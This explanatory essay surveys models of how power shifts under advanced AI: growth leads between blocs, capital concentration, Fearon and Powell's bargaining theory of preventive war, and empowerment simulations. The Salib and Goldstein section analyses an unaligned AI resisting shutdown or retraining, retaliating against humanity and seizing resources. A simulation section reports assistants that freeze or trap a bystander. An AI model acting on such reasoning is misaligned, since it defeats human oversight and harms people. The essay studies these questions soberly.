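The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks diffusion will matter much less than Davidson expects, and a lead of a few months might be enough. People copy technology at a human pace, because they have to buy a product, take it apart, work out how it functions and retool a factory. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, copying would not speed up to match, and a product would be obsolete by the time a follower had copied it. Spying would also become harder, because few or no humans would know the leader's secrets.

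Davidson's formula shows why a fixed delay matters more as growth speeds up. Suppose a follower can reproduce everything the leader has, but always a year late. With the same numbers as before, the leader's output is 10% larger than the follower's in year 40 (10 against 9.1) and twice as large in year 49 (100 against 50). If the growth rate were constant, a one-year delay would always produce the same percentage gap.

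Davidson replies that followers would have AI to help them. A German company could use Chinese AI or buy access to American AI, and he sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying. Kokotajlo answers that during such rapid progress, AI six months behind would be far less capable, and the leader would keep its best systems for itself. Davidson accepts that copying might then be too slow, but he thinks software progress could level off many years before the expansion of factories and robots does, giving followers time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects that by then the leader would already own more than half the physical capital that matters for further growth.

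Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how fast physical industry can expand. Davidson accepts that a leader could outgrow the world if it acquired more than half of the useful physical capital within about six months of software levelling off. He thinks this would require capital to double every three months or less, and he is unsure whether it could. Kokotajlo says he is extremely unconfident in his own picture. He also assumes that nobody attacks or blockades the leader, though other countries would have strong reasons to do so if they saw what was coming.

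### A model of leads that last and leads that fade

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, models the competition between a leading and a following bloc. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its early lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance on any timescale that matters. The model tracks how much better the leader's AI technology is (x), how much more widely the leader has put AI to work (z), and how much more hardware it has. If hardware is plentiful, and once the initial head start is over, the gaps in technology and use change as follows:

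change in x per year = ax + βz

change in z per year = ρx + bz

The number a is the rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself. If a is negative, diffusion closes the gap, and a value of −0.14 halves it in about five years. If a is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve AI further, and the gap widens. The number b is the same rate for the gap in use, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how much the leader's better technology widens its use of AI.

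A lead keeps growing if a is positive, or if a is negative but βρ is greater than ab. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if the gaps did not affect each other. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81 while ab is 0.04, and the lead grows. In another example, a and b are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead fades because βρ is 0.005, which is less than ab at 0.0625.

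A shortage of chips, data centres or energy limits how far the leader can spread its AI, but it still protects the leader against the follower if wealth and AI use reinforce each other strongly enough. A richer leader can buy more hardware, run more AI, learn more from it and become richer still.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months, drawing most of the other parameters at random from wide ranges. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in about half of the runs. In another 28%, the lead was reinforcing itself but the leader was still only about 30% richer on average. The lead faded in the remaining 21%. Longer head starts hardly affected how many leads faded, but they made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly to differences in productivity, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46% with a three-month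 head start to 62% with a two-year one.

These proportions depend heavily on the ranges chosen, so they are not forecasts. The range for a runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed that better AI speeds up its own improvement. Nearly four fifths of those runs ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. Sytsma had no empirical precedent for β and ρ, and sampled both across the full range from 0 to 1. The simulations are therefore better evidence about what the outcome depends on than about how likely it is. They suggest that extreme dominance depends mostly on whether AI progress speeds up further progress, although it can also occur without that.

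How much a follower can do also depends on whether progress is self-reinforcing. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented 93% of the 100-fold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing progress, but only 12% of those that arose with it. Strong measures to limit the spread of the leader's AI in other markets prevented 19% and 1%, respectively. Acting earlier helped, but the strongest restrictions still prevented only about a quarter of the gaps that involved self-reinforcing progress.

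The model leaves out things that could help the follower, such as trade in goods between the blocs and catch-up that speeds up as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that faster catch-up could stop the gap from growing without limit, though it would still be very large. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can rely on it, so the results do not cover a leader that loses control of its own AI. A 100-fold gap in income does not necessarily give the leader control over the follower. Sytsma says this depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices, which he does not model.

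### How quickly AI has spread so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI could split the world's economies as the Industrial Revolution did, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. It limits itself to AI that cannot do everything humans can, and collects estimates that such AI would add between about 1% and 45% to US output after ten years. But it also cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson of AI that could do every human task, in which output grows by 45% a year, faster than the AI systems' power grows in the table above.

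Shares of world output can change a lot even at ordinary growth rates. Europe's economy grew between 1980 and 2025, but the European Union's share fell from 27% to 14%, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

The resources needed to build AI are highly concentrated. The US had about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI in May 2025, although this estimate comes from a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the total. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. The state pays for much more of the work in China, spending an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that Chinese developers train almost all of their models on American hardware.

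The models were much closer together. A Microsoft report of November 2025, quoted by the Council of Economic Advisers, found that seven countries had a model among the world's best 200. Israel, the last of the seven, was 11 months behind the US, and China was closer, even though the US had three quarters of the computing capacity. Developers can shorten the delay further by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, as DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without reproducing it. Hardware is easier to withhold, and the US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

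AI use has spread even more widely. Only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic came from the US in late 2025, and middle-income countries accounted for half of generative AI use in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity. The Council of Economic Advisers is promoting the Trump administration's goal of American dominance in AI, but it takes most of these figures from outside sources such as Stanford University and the research group Epoch AI.

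This evidence supports Davidson's expectation that AI technology will spread unless someone works hard to stop it. It does not refute Kokotajlo, because the same delay could matter much more if growth were faster. If output grows by 3% a year, a country that is 11 months behind is less than 3% poorer. If the leader's output doubled every month, a country 11 months behind would produce about one two-thousandth as much.

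### Who owns the faster-growing power?

The AI systems in the opening example are unaligned, so none of their power counts as human power. If humans instead owned half of it, as aligned AI capital such as software, chips and robots, they would hold 54% of the total after 30 years rather than 8%, and their share would never fall below half. In the long run, a group's share of wealth approaches its share of whatever grows fastest. Humans could also build AI capital of their own. If they moved a tenth of their 99 units into it at the start, and it grew as fast as the rival's, their share would never fall below about 91%.

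This would protect humans as a group, but not necessarily most people. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revisits the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate among those who already own capital. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because the inequality that came from accumulating capital tended to correct itself. Machines needed workers, so as owners acquired more machines, workers became relatively scarce. Wages rose, and each additional machine earned its owner less.

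Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robotics to stop this correction. If machines can do all the work, including running other machines, owners can keep accumulating them without needing more workers. Economists would call capital and labour gross substitutes in this case, because each can take the other's place. People who lived on their wages could share in the growth only if they also owned capital or received some of it through taxes.

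Many people could not easily invest in AI either. Trammell and Patel point out that much of the new wealth arises in private companies, whose shares only large investors can buy. When they wrote, the sultan of Oman could invest in Elon Musk's company xAI, but an ordinary American could not hold its shares directly through a retirement account.

Patience would matter as well. Suppose two families start with equal amounts of AI capital that earns 30% a year. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other spends half. After 20 years, the first family owns 92% of their joint wealth. Patel expects that with full automation, the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors will probably control even the galaxies.

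Similar differences could open up between countries. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. Poor countries can now attract investment by offering cheap labour, but that labour would be worth little if machines did all the work. The fall in labour's value would also weaken part of Davidson's case for diffusion, which relies on the value of foreign workers as well as foreign factories. Germany could tax robots on its soil regardless of who owned them, but Davidson raises the possibility of American companies gradually buying most of the world's physical capital.

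Economist Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) responds to Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a worldwide progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht finds it hard to keep track of everything these claims involve, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, whether some investors earn better returns than others, and who actually pays a tax on capital. If equipment wears out quickly, for example, owners have to spend more of their returns replacing it, so their wealth grows more slowly.

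The blogger thezvi complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One assumption behind all these calculations is that people who own AI systems will still control what the systems do.

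## Bargaining and war when one side is overtaking the other

A party that is losing its lead may decide to fight while it is still ahead. But this motive doesn't fully explain how a shift in power could cause a war. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should prefer a bargain that reflects their relative strength.

The political scientist James Fearon illustrates the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states dispute $100. War would cost each of them $20 and give each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gave each side at least $31. Such splits exist even if one side is much stronger. If one state had an 80% chance of winning, war would be worth $60 to it and nothing to its rival, and both would prefer to split the money $80 to $20. A rising state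 should therefore get better and better deals without fighting.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still go to war. The first is that each state knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has an incentive to exaggerate. If two states were dividing $100 and both were certain of winning a war, fighting would be worth $80 to each after costs, and no split could satisfy both. The second is that a state that will be stronger later cannot commit now to honouring a bargain once it is stronger. This commitment problem can cause war even between states that know everything about each other.

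Robert Powell, another political scientist, argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that missing information is a poor explanation for some wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, even though after a few years of fighting the two sides usually understand each other's abilities well. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

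### A promise that the rising side would break

Suppose two sides divide a pie of size 1 now and another pie of size 1 later. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.8 now, but only 0.3 later. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war now takes both pies. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining side.

To prevent this, the rising side can give up the whole first pie. But once it is stronger, it could fight for the second pie and expect to get 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6, so it will not accept less than that. This leaves at most 0.4 for the declining side, whose total from peace is then at most 1.4. That is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

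War leaves the two sides with 1.8 in total, while peace would leave them with 2. Both would be better off if the declining side got 1.6 and the rising side got 0.4, since war gives them only 1.5 and 0.3. The rising side would willingly promise this split today. But to keep the promise, it would have to accept 0.4 of the second pie when it could get 0.6 by fighting, and both sides know that it would not.

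A smaller decline or a more destructive war would remove the reason to attack. If the declining side's later chance of winning were 0.5, its rival would insist on only 0.4 of the second pie, and peace could be worth 1.6 to the declining side. If instead fighting reduced each side's payoff by 0.2, attacking now would be worth 1.4 and peace could be worth 1.5.

Powell gives a general condition for when bargaining breaks down. War follows if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the rising side can secure 0.3 by force now and 0.6 later, an increase of 0.3, while the surplus is only 0.2.

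In one of Powell's models the rivalry continues indefinitely, power shifts once, and war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the declining side attacks when its chance is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no fall is large enough.

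The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states that are racing to build superintelligent AI, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. Under Powell's formula, a state that expected its chance of winning to fall from 50% to zero would have reason to attack unless the war would destroy at least a third of everything at stake. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict* models shifts in power that take many periods, and finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts may also cause preventive war.

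### What the declining side is afraid of

In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects its rival to attack later. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States had no reason to fear an Iraqi invasion of its own territory, but control of more oil would have given Iraq more bargaining power. If humans were the declining side, they could have a reason to attack an AI that did not intend to attack them.

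In Fearon's account of the First World War, German leaders feared that Russia's army was becoming too strong. A stronger Russia could have demanded more in the Balkans at Austria-Hungary's expense. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

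A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its future strength. In 18th- and 19th-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows, in a model without hidden information, that shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. They might, for example, create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. The commitment problem is therefore most dangerous when the source of a rival's growth is hard to limit or share.

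These models predict that a rising state will want to keep the peace, since it will be in a better position later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that some weak and rising states have started wars anyway, such as Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

Powell also describes a cause of war that does not require a shift in power. Peace can be expensive if each side must keep buying weapons to deter the other. Suppose that in the example above each side must spend 0.1 on deterrence in both periods, and that a war would end the need for it. Peace would then leave 1.6 to divide, compared with 1.8 after a war, so no division could give both sides as much as they expect from fighting. Humans who had to guard against a hostile AI forever could face the same choice, even if the AI never became stronger.

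### When a smaller share is worth accepting

Suppose instead that peace makes the second pie three times as large, perhaps because the two sides trade. War now would prevent this growth, so it is still worth 1.5 to the declining side. If the declining side keeps the peace and receives the first pie, it can later fight for the larger pie and expect 0.3 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the rising side has to leave it at least that much. Peace is therefore worth at least 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 to the declining side, which accepts it even though its share falls from the whole of the first pie to about 27% of the second.

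International relations scholars have long debated whether states would accept such a deal. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others, because a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. They may therefore refuse deals that would make everyone richer. Duncan Snidal replied that this concern matters most when there are only two states and weakens as the number grows, because a state that refuses to trade with one partner can fall behind all the others that do. Powell showed in 1991 that even states that ultimately care only about absolute gains can worry about relative ones if a rival could use its larger gain to attack them.

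Suppose that, in the same example, trade triples the second pie but also pays for weapons that cut the declining side's later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.1. The rising side could then get 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6 by fighting, which leaves at most 0.4 for the declining side. Peace is again worth at most 1.4 to the declining side, so it attacks, even though trade would have made the two sides together much richer.

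| Situation | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can give |
|---|---|---|
| Second pie is 1, later chance of winning is 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Second pie is 3, later chance of winning is 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Second pie is 3, later chance of winning is 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Some concessions directly make the side that receives them more powerful. In 1939 the Soviet Union invaded Finland after the Finns refused to give up a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says one of the main reasons they refused was that they expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more.

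But a series of small concessions need not lead to war. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory makes the state that receives it slightly stronger. The growing state always asks for little enough that its rival prefers to give in, so the two sides never fight. War breaks out only if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly changes the balance of power. So a party can lose a great deal of power without ever preferring to fight, and the absence of war does not mean that it has kept control.

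### A game between humans and AI

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply game theory to conflict between humans and AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider unaligned AI with roughly human-level abilities, which might escape human control but could not be sure of winning a war. They treat humans and AI as two players.

Each player can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. For the AI, it means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals.

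| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked.

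Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein state the assumptions behind that order: a successful attacker gains resources, attacks destroy some of what exists, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one. They accept that other games might fit the situation, but they consider the prisoner's dilemma plausible and the hardest case to solve.

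They also explain why a company would "attack" an AI that had done nothing wrong. Under current law the company owns the AI and can delete it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but an AI that resists may retaliate against anyone likely to side with the company, which could be all of humanity. The AI has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it has been shut down or given new ones. Threatening to punish it would not deter it, since it already expects an outcome as bad as any punishment.

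Unlike in Fearon's model, conflict can break out even if nobody's power changes. An AI whose power was growing would normally do better to wait, but only if it expected to survive long enough to benefit.

Repeating the game would not necessarily help either. Fearon compares two states to gunslingers when striking first gives a large advantage, because each gunslinger would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep the peace by threatening to retaliate, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't carry out that threat.

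### Rights that protect and rights to trade

One possible solution is to give AI systems the right not to be deleted or have their goals changed, while still letting humans make them work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI with this right obeys because it gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling. The humans who exploit it get 3,500. This peace depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

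Salib and Goldstein reject this solution for two reasons. First, it is fragile because it works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans keep more than 3,000. If attacking an undefended opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, both conditions could not be met. Second, it is hard to believe because every benefit to the AI is a cost to humans, who would be tempted to take the rights back. Citing Fearon, Salib and Goldstein add that if humans also expect the AI to become stronger, they have the declining side's reason to attack early.

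They propose that AI systems should instead have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. A contract between humans and AI not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But they could make ordinary bargains. For example, humans might offer an AI computing power to use for its own goals in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Both sides gain because each values what it receives more than what it gives up, and destroying the other would end all future gains.

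Suppose trade is worth an extra 500 a year to each side. After five years of peace, each has gained 5,500, which is more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful partner. An attacker loses its trading partner whether or not anyone is left to punish it, so trade could deter attacks even where the gunslingers' threats of revenge would fail.

However, trade does not remove the danger entirely. If one side expects the other to attack, it is better off attacking and getting 1,000 than getting nothing. Peace and war are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble with this, because they could talk to each other. Millions of people and many AI systems might find it harder. Salib and Goldstein think law would help even if no one could enforce it, because it would give everyone the same expectations.

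### What if humans have little to sell?

Trade protects humans only if an AI wants something humans can provide. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AI at some valuable tasks for a while. After that, their argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce either 100 units of research or 10 repairs, while a human can produce either 1 unit of research or 1 repair. The AI gives up 10 units of research to make a repair, while the human gives up only 1. If the AI gives the human 5 units of research in exchange for a repair, the AI gains 5 units and the human gains 4.

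This argument is a good reply to the claim that nobody would employ a less capable worker, but it compares trade only with no trade, not with taking the human's resources. If the AI could use the land and energy that support one person to run another copy of itself, it would gain 100 units of research an hour, compared with 5 from trading. It would have a reason to keep trading only if it would lose more than it gained by seizing the resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. They think AI will take longer to reach that point than many people expect, and they intend their proposal for the period before then.

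### Will a much stronger AI keep its bargains?

Contracts between people work because a court is stronger than either party. An AI stronger than any court could take what it had agreed to buy, like the superintelligent AI in the zinc example, which never trades. Salib and Goldstein argue that the declining side has a reason to attack early only when one side's gain is the other's loss, and that trade removes this reason because both sides gain.

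The example of the two pies supports this only in part. Growth made peace acceptable to the declining side because that side still had a 0.3 chance of winning a later war. If it had no chance, the rising side could take the whole second pie by force and lose 0.1 in the fighting, so it would leave the declining side at most 0.1. Peace would then be worth no more than 1.1 to the declining side, however large the second pie became, and it would do better by attacking now, which is worth 1.5.

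The result is different if the growth depends on the weaker side. Suppose that 2 of the 3 units in the second pie come from trade that a war would end. Even an AI that was certain to win could then get only 0.9 by fighting, so it could credibly promise humans as much as 2.1. Humans might get much less, because they would have no good alternative to the AI's offer, but the AI would have a reason to keep them as partners. So humans who are losing their share of power need to remain either dangerous to attack or worth trading with, and an AI that keeps improving may weaken both protections.

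Trade could even speed this up. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could sell computing power, among other things, but an AI might use it to become stronger as well as to pursue its other goals. Grieco worried about this kind of gain because the buyer can turn it into force. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law could deter an AI that owns property from fraud, violence or building up its own power by threatening to take that property away. This could work while human institutions can still enforce such penalties.

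## Simulated agents: when one agent's power costs another's

The zero-sum step in the growth argument is that one party's gain in power is always another's loss. Researchers can test this in simulations, where they can measure each agent's influence. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes early work by Philippe Capdepuy on agents that share a world and each try to increase their own influence over it. In some worlds, one agent could gain influence only if another lost it. In others, selfish agents all ended up with a lot of influence. In others again, they settled into something like a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

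### Measuring influence in bits

Capdepuy's agents were maximising their empowerment, a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. It is based on the mutual information between the agent's actions, A, and a later state of the world, S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the agent did. Both are measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty removed by the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Salge and colleagues define empowerment as the largest value of H(S) − H(S | A) that the agent could achieve by any way of choosing its actions. Empowerment therefore measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it, and is closer to power-to than to power-over.

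If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose two people are in locked cells of four squares each, with a corridor of eight squares between them, and one of them has a key that opens both doors. Given enough time, the key-holder can reach all 16 squares and has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. The prisoner can reach four squares and has 2 bits. If the key-holder gives the key away and neither lets the other out, the key-holder loses the 2 bits that the prisoner gains. If the key-holder makes a copy instead, the prisoner gains 2 bits and the key-holder loses nothing, so power is zero-sum here only if keys are scarce.

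Empowerment also distinguishes control from access. Suppose guards carry the prisoner to a random square every day, whatever the prisoner does. The prisoner could end up on any of the 16 squares, but the prisoner's actions would not help anyone predict which one, so the prisoner's empowerment is zero.

Empowerment, measured in bits, isn't zero-sum like the shares of power in the earlier examples, even when agents divide a fixed number of squares. If two agents divide 16 squares and one gets 12, they have about 5.6 bits between them. If each gets eight, they have 6. The even split gives a higher total because an extra square adds more empowerment to an agent that has few squares.

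### When two agents get in each other's way

*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, explains mathematically why some worlds are more competitive than others. One of the simplest cases is like two people who each have a switch for their own lamp. Each person controls one bit, and neither affects the other.

Now suppose both switches control the same lamp, as on a staircase. One person has complete control of the lamp if the other leaves their switch alone, and none if the other flips it at random. The two can never have more than one bit of control between them, so each can have only as much as the other leaves.

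In a third arrangement, each person votes for the lamp to be on or off, and a coin toss settles any disagreement. If they vote independently, they control at most half a bit between them. If they agree in advance to vote the same way, they control a full bit. Capdepuy and colleagues searched many similarly small systems and never found one in which coordination more than doubled the agents' joint control. Coordination increases what the pair control jointly, but not the total influence they have independently of their shared plan.

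Small changes to the rules can determine whether agents interfere with each other. Capdepuy and colleagues place two agents in a corridor where they cannot occupy the same tile. If each agent can only step left or right, the two control 2 bits between them, and coordination adds nothing. If they can also stand still, two agents that start side by side control 2.5 bits when they act independently and about 2.58 when they coordinate. Agents that start with two empty tiles between them control about 3.17 bits either way, because they cannot collide in a single step. The option to stand still gives the agents more control in total, but it also makes nearby agents interfere with each other.

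Agents can also depend on one another for empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated population in which each agent senses only how many others are in each direction. An agent on its own has no empowerment because nothing it does changes what it senses, while an agent in a dense crowd cannot move. Agents that evolved to maximise their own empowerment therefore formed clusters and other structures in which they were close enough to sense one another but still had room to move.

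### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI assistant that serves one person can reduce other people's influence without anyone intending it. For example, an assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for everyone else to meet. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates this problem on a grid of 25 squares with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching their own goal square, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Boxes and walls block their way. The assistant can move boxes. It learns by trial and error to help the user, and its training doesn't account for what happens to the bystander.

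To measure the harm, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over time and compare the total with that from a run in which the assistant acts at random. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered the bystander.

They prove a theorem about when this happens. A trade-off action increases the user's present and future empowerment and reduces the bystander's, compared with what the random assistant would produce. Suppose the trained assistant takes a total of η more of these actions than the random one, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ. The bystander then loses at least ηδ, and is worse off overall if this exceeds everything it gains from the assistant's other behaviour. For example, ten extra trade-off actions that each reduce its empowerment by 0.2 add up to a loss of 2, which outweighs a gain of 1.5 elsewhere.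 The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it makes clear that the assistant must take opportunities for harm often, not just have them, for the bystander to end up worse off.

Yang and colleagues then tested each of four kinds of assistant in 100 randomly generated layouts. They trained each kind for two objectives: to maximise the user's empowerment, or to work out the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

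| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without taking up space itself | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made little difference for the two weaker kinds of assistant but a large difference for the two stronger ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal freezes the bystander because the bystander's movements get in its way. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to interfere.

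More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. Among assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate of harm to the bystander fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues think this is because it had more ways to help the user and was less likely to harm the bystander while doing so. This is evidence against a simple version of the growth argument, in which every increase in a machine's abilities leaves other people with less power.

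The bystander also lost influence in different ways. Some assistants that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal and stayed there. Some that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and blocked it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and an assistant that could easily have freed it never did, because this would not have helped the user. The bystander counts as disempowered here because the comparison is with an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes move the box by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing.

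Other features of the experiment also make the percentages hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that made no real difference could appear to disempower the bystander about half the time by chance. Five of the eight rates lie between 43% and 61%, and only the 96% rate is clear evidence of regular harm. The program that generated the layouts was designed to put boxes beside the user and keep other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the tests favoured situations where the user needed help more than the bystander did. The experiment estimated empowerment only three moves ahead, and Salge and colleagues warn that a short horizon can hide important differences. With a one-step horizon, for instance, an agent with walls just beyond its next step seems as free as one in an open field.

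The layout can affect a bystander's power as much as the assistant's objective does. In a separate set of 110 layouts, where agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Yang and colleagues then trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more points, but the user earned fewer. Their interests conflicted, so somebody had to decide how much weight to give each. This remedy would also be harder to apply with many bystanders, because the assistant needs to know what each one can do.

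### What a stronger agent does with its strength

The assistant in Yang and colleagues' grids works for someone else, but *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) studies agents of unequal strength that pursue their own empowerment. The paper simulates two pendulums whose tips are connected by an elastic tendon. Each agent can twist only its own pendulum, and its empowerment is its ability to influence that pendulum's angle. Each agent tries to swing its pendulum upright, where the agent has the most influence.

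If one agent is much stronger, it reaches the upright position, stays there and holds the other down through the tendon. If they are similarly strong, both can be upright at once and have high empowerment, but each generally has less than a dominant agent that holds the other down. The stronger agent therefore has no selfish reason to make its partner more equal.

The result changes if one agent tries to maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other agent can then get upright in many cases where it is too weak to do so alone, and in more cases as the helper gets stronger. An increase in one agent's strength can therefore help or hinder the other, depending on the stronger agent's aim. This supports counting aligned AI as part of humans' power, although Shah and colleagues simply assign the helper its aim, and alignment researchers find it difficult to give an AI the aim they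 intend.

Large groups can also avoid a zero-sum struggle. Shah and colleagues simulate a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. With no other aim, they all end up facing the same way, and each loses most of its influence over its own direction. If each agent maximises its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the agents keep much more influence on average. Altruism can concentrate power as well as spread it. When 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximise the empowerment of one leader, the leader gains and the others give up much of their influence over their own direction.

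### POWER in games with several players

Alex Turner and colleagues developed a related measure called POWER, the reward an agent can expect if it receives a random goal and pursues it as well as possible. Suppose the goal is to reach a randomly chosen square among the prison's 16, for a reward of 1. The key-holder can always succeed, so its POWER is 1, while the prisoner succeeds a quarter of the time and has a POWER of 0.25.

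Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended this measure to several players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). They define a player's POWER as the best it can expect to do if everyone else's strategies stay fixed. They proved that in constant-sum games, where the players divide a fixed total, as in Taylor's unit-sum games, the players' POWER adds up to exactly that total in a Nash equilibrium and to more than that otherwise.

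For example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins $10 if the coins match, and the other wins $10 if they differ. If both are known to always show heads, either could guarantee winning $10 by choosing the right response, so their POWER totals $20. If both choose at random, neither can expect to win more than $5 on average, so their POWER totals $10. As players become more skilled, they make fewer mistakes for others to exploit, so power becomes scarcer.

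The prize is $10 either way, so bad play does not make everyone better off. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo finds it strange that a group should have more power when all its members are less competent. He suggests measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replies that this would make power look constant-sum when it is not. Another commenter finds the theorem rather obvious, but Turner says he had expected the players' POWER to add up to the same amount however they played.

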